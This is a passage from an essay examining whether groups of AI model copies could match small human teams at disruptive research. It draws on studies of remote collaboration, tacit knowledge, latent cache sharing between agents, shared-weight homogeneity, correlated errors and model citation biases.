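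If Cursor's agents avoided hard tasks because nobody owned them, naming an owner should be enough to get the tasks done, without a planner. If a planner suppresses ideas that workers still have, the questions they list privately after reading the plan should include unusual ones, but few of those should lead to an experiment. If a planner instead keeps such ideas from forming, as the results on leaders' openings suggest, that list should be more conventional than the one they wrote privately before reading the plan.

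The experimenter would have to run the experiment with groups of different sizes, say four copies and then 40. If a planner with three workers rejects as large a share of unusual ideas as a planner with 39, hierarchy makes the copies' research more cautious at any size, so it would not explain why a large group would be less disruptive than a small one.

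## Can copies exchange tacit ideas across separate contexts?

A new direction often begins as an idea its author can't yet put clearly into words, such as a sense that a result looks wrong. People who talk every day can work on such an idea together by sketching it or finishing each other's sentences, while those who exchange only reports have to wait until someone can write it down. Nobody can talk every day with forty colleagues, so a large team may lose more of these early ideas than a small one, even when no leader rejects them. Copies mostly communicate in writing, so they might lose such ideas too.

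### Working in the same city

*Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) compares teams whose members all worked in one city with teams spread over two or more. It covers 20.1 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4.1 million patents from 1976 to 2020, and counts a work as disruptive if its disruption index is above zero. Single-city teams produced disruptive work in 28% of papers and 67% of patents, compared with 22% and 55% for teams whose members worked more than 600 km apart.

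Most of this gap reflects other differences between the teams. Lin and colleagues found that the drop was only from 20.4% to 19.5% for papers and from 58.2% to 56.5% for patents after they controlled for field, period, team size, career age, the variety of members' knowledge, the strength of their ties and the individual authors.

Distance changed people's roles much more. According to authors' statements about who did what, the same scientist helped conceive the research 63% of the time in local teams and 51% of the time in remote ones, but was about equally likely to perform experiments in both. In remote teams, the chance that two authors conceived research together fell from 33% when they had equal citations to 23% when one had ten thousand times as many as the other. There was no such drop in local teams, where a junior and a famous author were as likely to conceive research together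 as two authors of equal standing.

Lin and colleagues conclude that early ideas are tacit and need close contact, while later work is easier to write down and divide across cities. The data on roles fit this account but do not test it directly, because a scientist may join a distant team that needs a particular skill after someone else has had the idea. Disruption also falls with distance among teams of the same size, so this effect can help explain why small teams are more disruptive only if members of large teams have less close contact. That seems likely, but the study did not measure it.

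### A laser that nobody could build from instructions

In 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser. For *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He found nobody who had succeeded using written sources alone, though several had tried. Laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning a laboratory that already had a working laser, or by exchanging staff.

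Collins explains one reason in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The laser needed a large, heavy capacitor, which stores electric charge. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, but then the wire to the upper electrode was too long. A long wire has a high inductance, meaning it resists sudden changes in current, and this stopped the laser from working. Visitors to a successful laboratory saw a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and built one too.

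The experts didn't always know which details mattered. One laboratory gave others the equations for its curved electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group couldn't achieve that precision. Another succeeded with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American group succeeded with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

These laboratories were copying a device that already existed, so the case is better evidence about skills than about new ideas. A later case shows that close contact can also help researchers persist with an uncertain result. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins describes how a Glasgow group tried to repeat Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal vibrates after being set in motion. No Western laboratory had matched them in about 20 years. After a week's visit in each direction, the Glasgow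 group still couldn't repeat the measurements, but they had watched a Russian colleague work and trusted him enough to keep trying for another year. They succeeded in 1999, during his next visit.

### Distant fields in one person's experience

Some ideas may combine more easily inside one person than between people. In a 2017 preprint, Wu and colleagues found that combinations of sources were most surprising in teams of eight to ten. To explain this, they suggest that distant ideas are more likely to reach publication when they are combined in the experience of a few members than when they are spread across many.

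The data don't show where the combinations arose, though a physicist who also trained in biology can see a link between the two fields without having to explain either to a colleague. If combinations always arose best within one person's experience, those of single authors should be the most surprising, but those of eight-person teams are more surprising. The decline in surprise among larger teams could also come from pressure to agree. The rise and later decline in surprise can't explain why one author is more disruptive than eight, because disruption falls from the second member on, while combinations are still becoming more surprising.

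A model's training text covers nearly every field, so a single copy has knowledge of both physics and biology in its weights. Seven more copies add no new fields. If human teams produce more surprising work as they grow to eight members because they pool what they know, groups of copies should show no such rise. They should also avoid any decline at larger sizes caused by the difficulty of explaining one field to a specialist in another.

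A copy that knows two fields may still not connect them. Its output depends on its context, so a copy that has read only chemistry papers for a week may never bring up a relevant fact from geology. An experimenter could test this by scoring the reference lists of papers by one, eight and twenty copies the way Wu and colleagues scored papers by people.

### What copies share from the start

Copies have tacit knowledge in their weights. A model can write grammatical sentences, or choose a sensible first test for a faulty program, without being able to state the rules it follows. People pass on such skills through long apprenticeship, but every copy starts with them.

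The weights come mostly from what people have written, though, so all the copies also lack whatever nobody wrote down. The weights may contain the detail about the laser's wire, because Collins has since described it in print, but probably not a similar trick that a laboratory discovered last month.

A copy's context holds what it learns during a project. An operator can save all of it, whereas a physicist's memory of a week at the bench is hard to extract. If another copy with the same weights receives the same context, it computes the same internal state, apart from tiny rounding differences, and is about as likely as the original to have the next idea. Copies can therefore, in principle, pass on everything they learn, but they usually pass on a summary because the full record is long.

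Collins lists five kinds of knowledge that scientists pick up from laboratory visits, and a summary doesn't lose all of them equally:

- Concealed knowledge, which an expert keeps back or a journal has no room for. The full log of a copy's work would reveal it.
- Mismatched salience, where the expert doesn't realise that a detail needs explaining and the learner doesn't know to ask. Copies have this problem too, because the writer of a summary has to guess what its readers will need.
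- Ostensive knowledge, which someone has to point to or demonstrate. Copies can exchange images and data files, but not the feel of an instrument.
- Unrecognized knowledge, where an expert does something important without realising it. If a copy did it by running a command, the command is in the log.
- Uncognized knowledge, such as the ability to form sentences, which people use without knowing how. For copies, this is in the weights.

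### One failed experiment

Suppose a copy tests whether a small language model learns better when its training texts are ordered from easy to hard. The first run uses too much memory, so the copy halves the number of texts the model processes at once. In the second run, the error falls unusually fast, jumps when the hard texts begin, and ends at 3.16, compared with 3.10 for ordinary training. The copy notes that the jump is odd, but it has used up its computing budget and moves on.

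It then posts a summary reporting that easy-to-hard order gave an error of 3.16 against 3.10 and is not promising. The summary omits the fast start, the jump and the halved setting.

A second copy that reads only the summary can avoid repeating the experiment, but it can't tell why the idea failed. If the first copy saved its code, the second could find the halved setting and run the whole experiment again. With the complete log, it could see the jump at once and try introducing the hard texts gradually. But it has no reason to open the log after reading the summary, so this is a case of mismatched salience.

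An operator could reduce the problem by asking every copy to report anything odd, as Cursor did when it had its workers return notes on their findings and concerns. But a copy wouldn't report a detail that seemed ordinary at the time, such as the halved setting.

### Sharing text and whole contexts

Text loses some information even when the writer knows what the reader needs. In *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026), three agents each read at least 40,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles and wrote a report for a fourth agent, which had to answer a question the writers also knew. With models from three families, the reports contained between 87.5% and 91.1% of the necessary evidence. If each retelling kept 90%, 73% would remain after three. A copy writing up an experiment doesn't know what another copy will want to ask next month,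 so it may leave out more.

An operator can avoid this loss by copying the whole context into a new instance. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an ordinary subagent starts without the earlier conversation, while a "fork" inherits all of it. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) reports that a forked subagent in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also receives its parent's history and then works independently, and that the two can share the stored computation for the history they have in common.

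*AOrchestra* (2026) compared three ways to brief subagents on 50 tasks from GAIA, a test for AI assistants. Subagents did best when the agent in charge selected and compressed the relevant history for them. Those that received only an instruction lacked important details from earlier steps, and those that received the full history also got a lot of irrelevant material. Selecting the history works when the agent in charge can tell what is relevant, which is harder when a result is surprising.

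Splitting one context is also easier than merging several. Forks of the same parent start with the same text, but what each learns afterwards stays in its own context. To combine their experience, one copy has to read what every fork has added since the split. *Spine* (2026) points out that agents also usually have to process shared material again if different text comes before it.

### Passing internal states

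A copy can also send another copy part of its internal state instead of words. As a language model reads, it stores numbers for each token in a key-value cache and uses them to produce each new token. If another copy with the same weights receives this cache, it can continue as if it had read the text itself.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system in which agents reason without writing words and pass on their entire cache. The paper reports accuracy up to 14.6% higher than with other methods across nine tests of mathematics, science, common sense and coding, with answers at least four times as fast and 71–84% fewer output tokens.

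*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested whether the gains in accuracy come from what the sender worked out, by giving some receiving agents the cache from a different question. On standard tests that the receiver could solve alone, this made almost no difference. For the Qwen3 models, accuracy with the right cache exceeded accuracy with the wrong one by less than 2.8 percentage points, the average gain that Zou and colleagues had reported for agents working in sequence. On medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but replacing it with one from another question lowered it by only 0.4. Much of the apparent benefit therefore didn't depend on what the sender had worked out.

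The results were very different when only the sender had the necessary facts. In the main experiment, the receiver answered every question correctly with the right cache and 23–25% correctly with a cache of irrelevant facts, about chance for four options. So internal states can carry private information, such as what one copy learned from its own experiment. But the receiver also answered every question correctly when it saw the facts as plain text, so the test doesn't show that a cache carries more than a complete written record would.

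Mistakes can spread this way too. When receivers got a cache with the wrong set of facts, about 64% of their answers followed those facts. Someone looking for such a mistake has no readable message to check. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of these methods, recommends them only if the agents work closely together, exchanging words is their main use of resources, and developers can interpret the channel well enough to find faults.

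Memory is a more immediate limit. For one medium-sized model, Qwen3 8B, the cache takes 144 kibibytes per token, so 120,000 tokens of articles need almost 18 gigabytes. When Rossi and colleagues sent the complete caches of three agents to a fourth, the fourth never had enough room left to answer. Their solution, CacheBack, uses the receiver's question to select the relevant parts of each cache. Compared with text reports from models of the same size, CacheBack raised accuracy by 7.3 to 20.7 percentage points and was 1.3 to 8 times as fast. It also kept slightly more of the evidence, for example 95.8% instead of 89.5% with Qwen3 8B.

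CacheBack works well when the receiver already has a question, but it could miss details that lead to a new one. If the receiver asks which training method had the lowest error, its selection will favour final scores over an odd jump in the middle of a failed run. Rossi and colleagues tested questions with known answers, so it is a guess that this problem would arise in research.

### Training on the group's experience

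A developer can also train what copies have learned into the weights of the next version. *Mosaic* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on sessions in which a main agent delegates searches to subagents, each with a fresh context, and then uses their results. Such training can draw on the work of a whole group.

Retraining is probably the closest equivalent to apprenticeship, because it can pass on a habit that no copy ever described. If copies that look at the whole error curve get better results than those that look only at the final score, training may strengthen that habit in every later copy. A single failed experiment is less likely to have an effect, because it earned no reward and is one record among perhaps thousands. Retraining is therefore better suited to skills that copies have used successfully many times than to half-formed ideas, which usually have not succeeded even once.

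### What fuller sharing does to separate groups

For now, copies, like people, can have close contact with only a limited number of others. Suppose each copy has a context window of a million tokens, and the history of its project takes up 200,000. In a group of four, every copy can read all four histories and still have 200,000 tokens for further work. In a group of forty, a copy that reads four histories in full must rely on summaries of the other 36. A large group would then lose more half-formed ideas than a small one, as large human teams are thought to. Longer contexts and better selection of material would reduce this loss. If copies could share everything perfectly, as Dwarkesh expects, the loss would disappear.

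But full sharing would turn separate groups into one. In the laser case, the laboratory that failed to machine its electrodes could have saved about six months and £2,000 if it had known what the others were doing. Yet if every laboratory had first absorbed the experts' belief that the electrodes had to be precise, perhaps nobody would have tried a banister rail.

Whether sharing pays depends on how much variety it removes. Suppose ten separate groups each have a 10% chance of finding a promising new direction. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. Now suppose that full sharing doubles each group's chance to 20%. If the groups remain independent, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 89%. If they all pursue the same idea, it falls to 20%. Sharing breaks even at about five independent directions, since

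1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.67

Copies that have seen each other's conclusions tend to adopt the majority view, so an operator can't assume that five directions would survive.

However, the operator can choose what copies share and when. Members of a small group could share their full contexts from the start, when ideas are hardest to put into words, while groups share nothing with one another until each has tested an idea of its own. The groups could then exchange complete logs with the verdicts removed. A copy in another group would see the fast start and the sudden jump before it learned that a colleague had given up on the idea.

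## Do shared weights give copies the same ideas?

Keeping groups of copies apart preserves variety only if the groups would have had different ideas anyway. Separate human teams usually do, because their members differ in training and taste. Copies of one model share both, to a degree with no close human counterpart, so two copies may make the same proposal without communicating.

### How the same weights produce the same proposal

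A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies with identical instructions therefore start with the same probabilities. Like two rolls of the same loaded die, their choices don't affect each other but tend to match.

Suppose a model that has to make training cheaper suggests one method 80% of the time, another 15% of the time and a third 5% of the time. The chance that two isolated copies suggest the same method is

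0.8<sup>2</sup> + 0.15<sup>2</sup> + 0.05<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.67

If the three methods were equally likely, it would be 0.33.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to expect models to suggest some scientific ideas more often than others. Models learn from published papers, which mostly leave out failed experiments and favour ideas that fit prevailing theory. Developers then train the models to give responses that human raters prefer, and raters tend to prefer what they already believe. Someone who asks for new battery materials may therefore keep getting the families of materials that already dominate the literature.

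The odds change once the copies' contexts differ, for example after they run different first experiments. Identical weights should therefore make copies most alike at the start of a project, when they choose a direction.

### Four thousand ideas on one topic

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) reports an early measurement, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics in language processing, such as coding and factual accuracy. The prompts included ten papers drawn at random from a list of relevant ones, along with the titles of all earlier ideas and a request not to repeat them.

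To find duplicates, the researchers turned each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for unrelated texts. An idea counted as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas were not duplicates, and new ones became rarer as the model kept writing. Blind reviewers still rated the best of the model's ideas as more novel than ideas from human experts. A proposal can therefore look original on its own even if many other copies would make it too.

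The figure of 200 may be too low, because each idea had to differ from every earlier one, so the chance of a false match grew with each idea. If the test wrongly matched a new idea to any given earlier one 0.1% of the time, and these mistakes were independent, it would reject a new 1,001st idea 63% of the time.

### How many ideas a thousand proposals cover

Some repetition would occur even if a model had no favourites. Suppose there are 200 distinct ideas and each proposal is equally likely to be any of them. After n proposals, the expected number of distinct ideas is about

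200 × (1 − e<sup>−n/200</sup>)

because e<sup>−n/200</sup> is roughly the chance that all n proposals miss a particular idea. So 200 proposals cover 200 × (1 − e<sup>−1</sup>), or about 126 ideas, and 1,000 proposals cover about 199.

Unequal chances make coverage worse, because most proposals go to ideas the group already has. Suppose ten favourites get 80% of the proposals and the other 190 ideas split the remaining 20%. Each proposal then has an 8% chance of landing on a given favourite and about a 0.1% chance of landing on any one of the others. 200 proposals cover only about 46 ideas, and 1,000 cover about 134. Covering 199 takes about 4,700 proposals.

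If each copy makes one proposal, a group of 200 has about one distinct idea for every four copies, and a group of 1,000 has about one for every seven or eight. Shared weights therefore mean that each extra copy adds fewer new ideas, but a large group of isolated copies still has more ideas in total than a small one.

Human teams can be just as attached to their favourite ideas as copies are and still cover more ideas between them, because their favourites differ. Suppose twenty teams make ten proposals each, and 80% of each team's proposals come from ten favourites that no other team shares. Their 200 proposals would cover about 129 ideas, nearly three times as many as 200 proposals from copies. Real teams in the same field share some favourites, so the actual difference would be smaller.

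### Similar wording or the same idea?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto for a social media page. The average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, and two related models produced the same motto word for word.

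Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these figures lack a suitable comparison, because two responses to the same request share a subject, length and style even when their ideas differ. They identified pairs with different ideas in two ways and found that these pairs typically had a similarity of about 0.7, with 20–32% above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains, but the raw scores exaggerate it. Models usually compare time to a river, but people have done so since Heraclitus, and neither study had a usable human sample to test whether models repeat ideas more than people do.

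Labelling the ideas avoids the problem with similarity scores. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5% involved a river. The other 36 comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier, appeared much less often. This looks like the example with unequal chances, in which rare ideas exist but take many attempts to find. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors at once, so a copy asked for a list may include ideas it would rarely choose first.

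Bisht and colleagues ran a similar test with scientific hypotheses. They gave 12 frontier models from four companies 102 papers on materials and biology, and asked for new hypotheses to extend each one. For the materials papers, the average similarity was 0.72 between hypotheses from the same model and 0.64 between those from different companies' models. They also calculated a Vendi score, which converts similarities into an effective number of distinct items. For materials, ten hypotheses from one model counted as 2.9 distinct hypotheses, and ten from ten different models counted as 3.6. For biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

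Schaeffer and colleagues' objection applies to these totals too. On the standard definition of the Vendi score, ten completely different hypotheses that each had a similarity of 0.7 to the others would count as only 3.2. Comparing one model with ten is more informative, and it suggests that changing the model adds little variety. But a measure that barely separates different ideas could miss some of the added variety.

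*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compared ideas from real papers with ideas that models produced from the literature available before those papers. The models' ideas covered a substantially narrower range of types, across model families and fields, and tended to combine existing work. *IdeaTaste* (2026) reports that AI agents arrived at the research directions that people were pursuing but proposed different ideas within them. The agents matched the problems and motivations of human papers many times more often than their approaches. Counting directions alone would therefore miss much of the difference between copies and people.

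### The same mistakes

Copies that share a false belief may all rule out the same promising direction. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), whose largest comparison covered 349 models, found that even different models often give the same wrong answer. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models made more similar errors, so better models' errors won't necessarily be more independent.

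*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can make a group's answers less accurate. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Some of the agreement may be due to tempting wrong options, which people might have chosen too.

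Copies can also make the same mistake in a research project. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, Jihan Kim (2026) gave the same task to sixteen isolated sessions of a model recorded as Claude Opus 5. The agents searched a database of 12,499 metal-organic frameworks (porous crystals that can store gas) for the one that would deliver the most methane. Fifteen of them chose the same wrong framework, because its database entry lacked the negative ions that sit between the crystal's layers, which made the material look more porous than it is. The sixteenth agent avoided the mistake only because it never examined that entry.

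At least ten agents noticed something odd about the material, such as its low density, but thought it explained the material's performance. Kim also required half of the agents to pass extra checks, including a rerun of the final calculation. These checks missed the mistake because it was in the data, not the calculation. Human chemists might have missed it too, and Kim had no human teams for comparison. Even so, agreement from a second or third copy added almost no evidence that the winner was real.

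### How isolated copies drift apart

Kim's sixteen agents worked in very different ways before they reached the same answer. All of them began by submitting a simulation, but no two had the same first five actions. Some trained a quick predictive model, some ran rough simulations of as many materials as possible, and others worked through the database slowly. Each agent reported screening between 106 and 5,006 materials. Eight agents also designed new structures, which the task allowed but did not require.

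Eleven of the agents reported the same best material among the valid entries, and each of the top nine materials in an independent calculation appeared in at least one agent's report. This agreement was a success because the task had a right answer, but copies looking for a new question have no such answer to converge on.

Different histories can also produce lasting differences in results. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran eight copies of one agent separately on a programming problem. The copies' best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100, and the gaps remained after much more computation. Using an AI judge to compare the copies' programs, the researchers found five clusters, which they call "idea basins". Each copy mostly stayed in one cluster and refined its existing work. The number of clusters depends partly on the clustering method, but the copies clearly did not all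 repeat the same attempt.

The four agents in *Athanor* (2026) varied less. Their task was to improve a language model through further training. Within an hour, all four had chosen the same public collection of reasoning examples as their main data source, and none ran a controlled test of it against another source. They used only 27 of the 447 available datasets. At hour 36, one agent noted that every model the team had trained depended on that collection, and started a new line of work with other data.

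Shared weights may not be the only reason the agents had similar ideas, because they could also read one another's files. Anthropic's nine copies settled on similar ideas when they had no separate starting points, but they shared a forum, which may also have contributed.

### Which ways of varying copies work?

The simplest way to get more varied ideas from copies is to raise the temperature, which makes sampling more random by evening out the odds of likely and unlikely tokens. But this changes one token at a time, so a copy may express the same idea in different words. Jiang and colleagues combined a high temperature with min-p, a sampling method that removes the least likely tokens, and 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that nobody had shown that min-p increases variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

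Instructions can help more. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, such as asking the model to avoid clichés. The most effective rewording cut the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this increase could be due to chance, and they did not measure quality.

*Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (Ibrahim, Azad and Baten, 2026) measured both variety and quality. Three models wrote slogans, short stories and unusual uses for everyday objects, in sets of 150 responses. In one condition, the experimenters prompted the model for a response that would stand out from others to the same task. In another, the model first listed five broad directions, and the experimenters assigned 30 responses to each. The table shows how much each condition increased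 the average distance between two responses (1 minus their similarity) compared with ordinary separate responses.

| Model | Instruction to stand out | Instruction and assigned directions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.06 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.05 | +0.13 |

Both methods raised automatic quality scores. With GPT-5.4, the combined method used 1.6 times as many tokens as ordinary responses. Showing each instance ideas from two others and telling it to differ from them gave about the same variety but used 3.7 times as many tokens as ordinary responses.

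This is good evidence that more variety doesn't have to lower quality, but software did the scoring and none of the tasks was research. The model also wrote its own list of directions, so separate groups of copies using this method might end up with the same five. In Anthropic's experiment, the experimenters supplied the starting points, and the copies that had them made much more progress on a real research problem.

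Personas are less reliable. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary personas made instances differ from each other but narrowed the range of each instance's ideas.

Clearing a copy's context has worked on long technical tasks. In Cai and colleagues' method, fork-and-flush, four new copies inherit a project's files but not the conversation that produced them. Each works for a while, and the project continues from the highest-scoring copy. On 13 tasks, with scores scaled from 0 to 1, the method averaged 0.78, compared with 0.47 for a single long run and 0.54 for the best of four separate runs with the same total computation.

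Both parts of the method, clearing the conversation and starting several copies, seem to matter. On 11 of the tasks, a single run averaged 0.45. Clearing the conversation alone raised this to 0.55, starting several copies alone to 0.57, and doing both to 0.71. A long conversation apparently keeps a copy close to its early ideas, even when its files would support different ones. But the method discards every copy except the current best one, so it would probably drop a new direction that took longer to produce good results.

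The evidence for mixing models is weaker. In Bisht and colleagues' test, which did not measure quality, mixing added less than one effective hypothesis. In the debate experiments, mixed teams still had a low ceiling.

Giving copies different data could correct errors that different instructions can't. If half of Kim's agents had used a database that included the missing ions, they would probably have ranked the false winner lower, and the disagreement might have exposed the mistake. Small differences in what the copies read may not be enough, though, since Si and colleagues put randomly chosen papers in their prompts and the model still repeated itself.

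An operator could also train each copy further on different material. Their weights would then differ, so they would no longer strictly be copies, and they might resemble human teams with different educations. But training on one another's output could make them more alike. Bisht and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model picked up another model's tendencies after training only on number sequences the other model had generated.

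### Many small teams or one team repeated?

Isolated copies with the same instructions and data are more like one team repeating a project than many different small teams. Repetition has some value, because chance events early in a project can lead each attempt in a different direction. But every attempt starts with the same preferred ideas, and an idea that the model almost never proposes will probably be missing from all of them.

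Assigning copies different starting points makes them somewhat more like separate teams, and giving them different data should do so further. An operator can measure the effect by collecting several proposals from each group of copies. If proposals from different groups differ no more, on average, than proposals from the same group, the groups count as one team, even if the operator kept them apart.

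## Would copies search older and less popular work?

What a team reads affects which ideas it has, and small human teams read differently from large ones. In *Small Teams Think Deep*, Lingfei Wu writes that how teams treat the history of their field appears to be the main reason small and large teams differ in how disruptive their work is. If he is right, how disruptive copies' work would be depends largely on what they would read and choose to build on.

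### What small and large teams cite

Wu and colleagues measured two features of each paper's references. Search depth is the references' average age when the paper was published, and search popularity is their median citation count. For example, if a paper from 2010 cites works from 2008, 2005 and 1979, which have 900, 40 and 12 citations respectively, its search depth is (2 + 5 + 31)/3, or about 12.7 years, and its search popularity is 40.

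In papers, patents and software, larger teams had newer and more popular references. Of single-author papers, 7.2% were among the 5% with the oldest references, compared with 1.6% of papers by teams of ten.

Small teams also waited longer for recognition. Wu and colleagues measured this with the "Sleeping Beauty index", which is zero if a paper's citations rise in a straight line, negative if most citations come early, and high if the paper goes uncited for years before a sudden burst. In the 2017 preprint, the average index for teams of one or two was four times that for teams of ten. In the published study, which uses percentiles instead, the average for the smallest teams was twice as high. Because of this delay, citation counts over five years can be misleading.

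According to the preprint, large teams "cannot be less aware" of older, less popular work, because they have more people from more areas. If so, they know the work and choose not to build on it. That awareness is plausible for the team as a whole, but one member's memory of a 1979 paper helps only if that person mentions it and the others listen. Some large teams also have little choice about citing recent work, because a group that uses a new instrument has to cite the recent papers that describe it.

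### How obscure references raise the disruption score

The disruption index itself creates part of the link between reading habits and disruption. Take a paper with N later citations and only one reference. If *a* of the later papers also cite the reference, and *b* other papers cite only the reference, the index becomes

D = (N − 2a) / (N + b)

The score is negative only if *a* is more than half of N. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) point out in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that this is impossible if the reference has fewer than N/2 citations. A paper with 100 citations that builds on a work with 40 citations scores at least (100 − 80)/100 = 0.2, even if it only refines that work.

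Real papers have many references, but citing obscure work still makes a high disruption score easier to get. Wu recalls that the idea behind the index led him to predict that small teams would cite older and less visible work. The pattern he then found is evidence of how teams search, but not independent evidence that searching this way makes research disruptive. The choice of index also affects findings about team size. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) uses a different index and reaches the opposite conclusion, which Lin, Yang and Wu dispute.

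### What models cite from memory

A model's training text covers far more literature than any human team could read. Copies are therefore in much the same position as the large teams in the preprint's argument. The question is which of this literature they would use.

In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the title, abstract and publication details of 10,000 papers. They asked it to suggest as many references as each paper had, without using a search tool. About 43% of its suggestions matched a real work in their database. Of those, about 90% were among the most-cited 10% of their field and year. Over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the papers' own references.

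To check whether GPT-4o's references were more popular only because it remembered famous papers correctly and garbled the details of obscure ones, Algaba and colleagues compared those that were real with an equal number of each paper's most-cited references. GPT-4o's were still more popular. They had the same median year as the human references, and fewer of them dated from before 2000.

The preference for popular work also appears in newer models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and found that the real works they cited had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for papers in the same fields. This comparison exaggerates the bias, because human authors also cite works more popular than the average paper.

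In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 1,746 papers from language-processing conferences in 2025, removed each sentence that contained a citation, and asked six models to write a replacement with the same number of references. The models' references had up to 4.5 times as many citations as the original references. The gap was largest in sentences that cited a work as support. It was much smaller in sentences that disagreed with a work or compared it with a rival, and there two of the models chose papers less popular than the original references.

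In those critical sentences, the models' references were also 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the authors'. All 1,746 papers appeared after the models' training ended, so the models could not have known the latest work, but Liu and colleagues found the same pattern among works old enough for every model to know. The authors' references in such sentences averaged 2.25 years old, so even with the largest gap, the models' references averaged only about five and a half years old, which is too recent to count as forgotten work.

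The models sometimes cite older work, as small teams do, but they mostly cite popular work, as large teams do. Algaba and Liu and their co-authors also found that models cite papers with fewer authors than human researchers do. That could lead the copies to more disruptive papers, but *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which models' recommendations favoured incremental research over highly disruptive research.

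Copies may be better than people at discovering good work by strangers, because they have no friends whose papers they have already read in draft. In Liu and colleagues' data, 7–10% of the human authors' citations were to their own work or that of direct collaborators, compared with at most 1.6% of the models'. At present, though, the models mostly cite famous researchers.

### Choosing from thirty papers

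Famous papers appear more often in training text and may rank higher in search results. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without this advantage. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a large one. For each task, they gave a model 30 of these papers, chosen at random, and had it write a short review or position piece that cited at most ten. They kept the real titles and abstracts but invented the authors' names, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts.

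All eleven models favoured some papers heavily, and largely the same ones. The most-cited tenth of the papers received 23–30% of a model's citations, compared with 15.6% if it had chosen at random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never cited 20 of the 120 papers, although each appeared in about 30 tasks. If it had picked ten of the 30 papers at random each time, the chance of missing a given paper every time would have been

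(2/3)<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.000005

More copies of this model would mostly have cited the same papers again. Even the best mixture of different models kept 55% of the excess concentration.

Eight human experts who did some of the same tasks showed no such shared preference. Their choices were close to random, which could mean that their opinions varied or that they didn't choose very carefully. One expert did 41 of the 53 tasks, so this is weak evidence about experts in general.

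The experiment shows that giving forty copies a neglected paper may not be enough to get any of them to use it. All the papers came from 2015–2022 and had between 50 and 500 citations, so the experiment doesn't show whether copies favour old or popular work when they can't see its age or popularity.

### What research agents find when they search

A research copy can usually search a database instead of relying on memory, but current agents miss many relevant papers. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven research agents found only 21% of the papers that experts had cited in surveys of a topic. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) reports that keyword searches miss most of the relevant literature and that a system also following citation links finds about ten times as much.

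Following links takes a copy back to earlier work, but it also favours popular work. Suppose a copy reads the reference lists of 20 papers in its field. If 40% of papers in the field cite a famous work, the copy is almost certain to find it. If only 1% cite an obscure one, the chance is

1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.18

Repeated searches can help, because their results vary more than the models' preferences suggest. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) ran the same request three times on each of three commercial research tools. Even with the most consistent tool, about 70% of the references changed between runs. Only three of the 157 research papers cited appeared in all nine reports. The test covered a single topic, but it suggests that ten copies searching separately would find many papers that one copy would miss.

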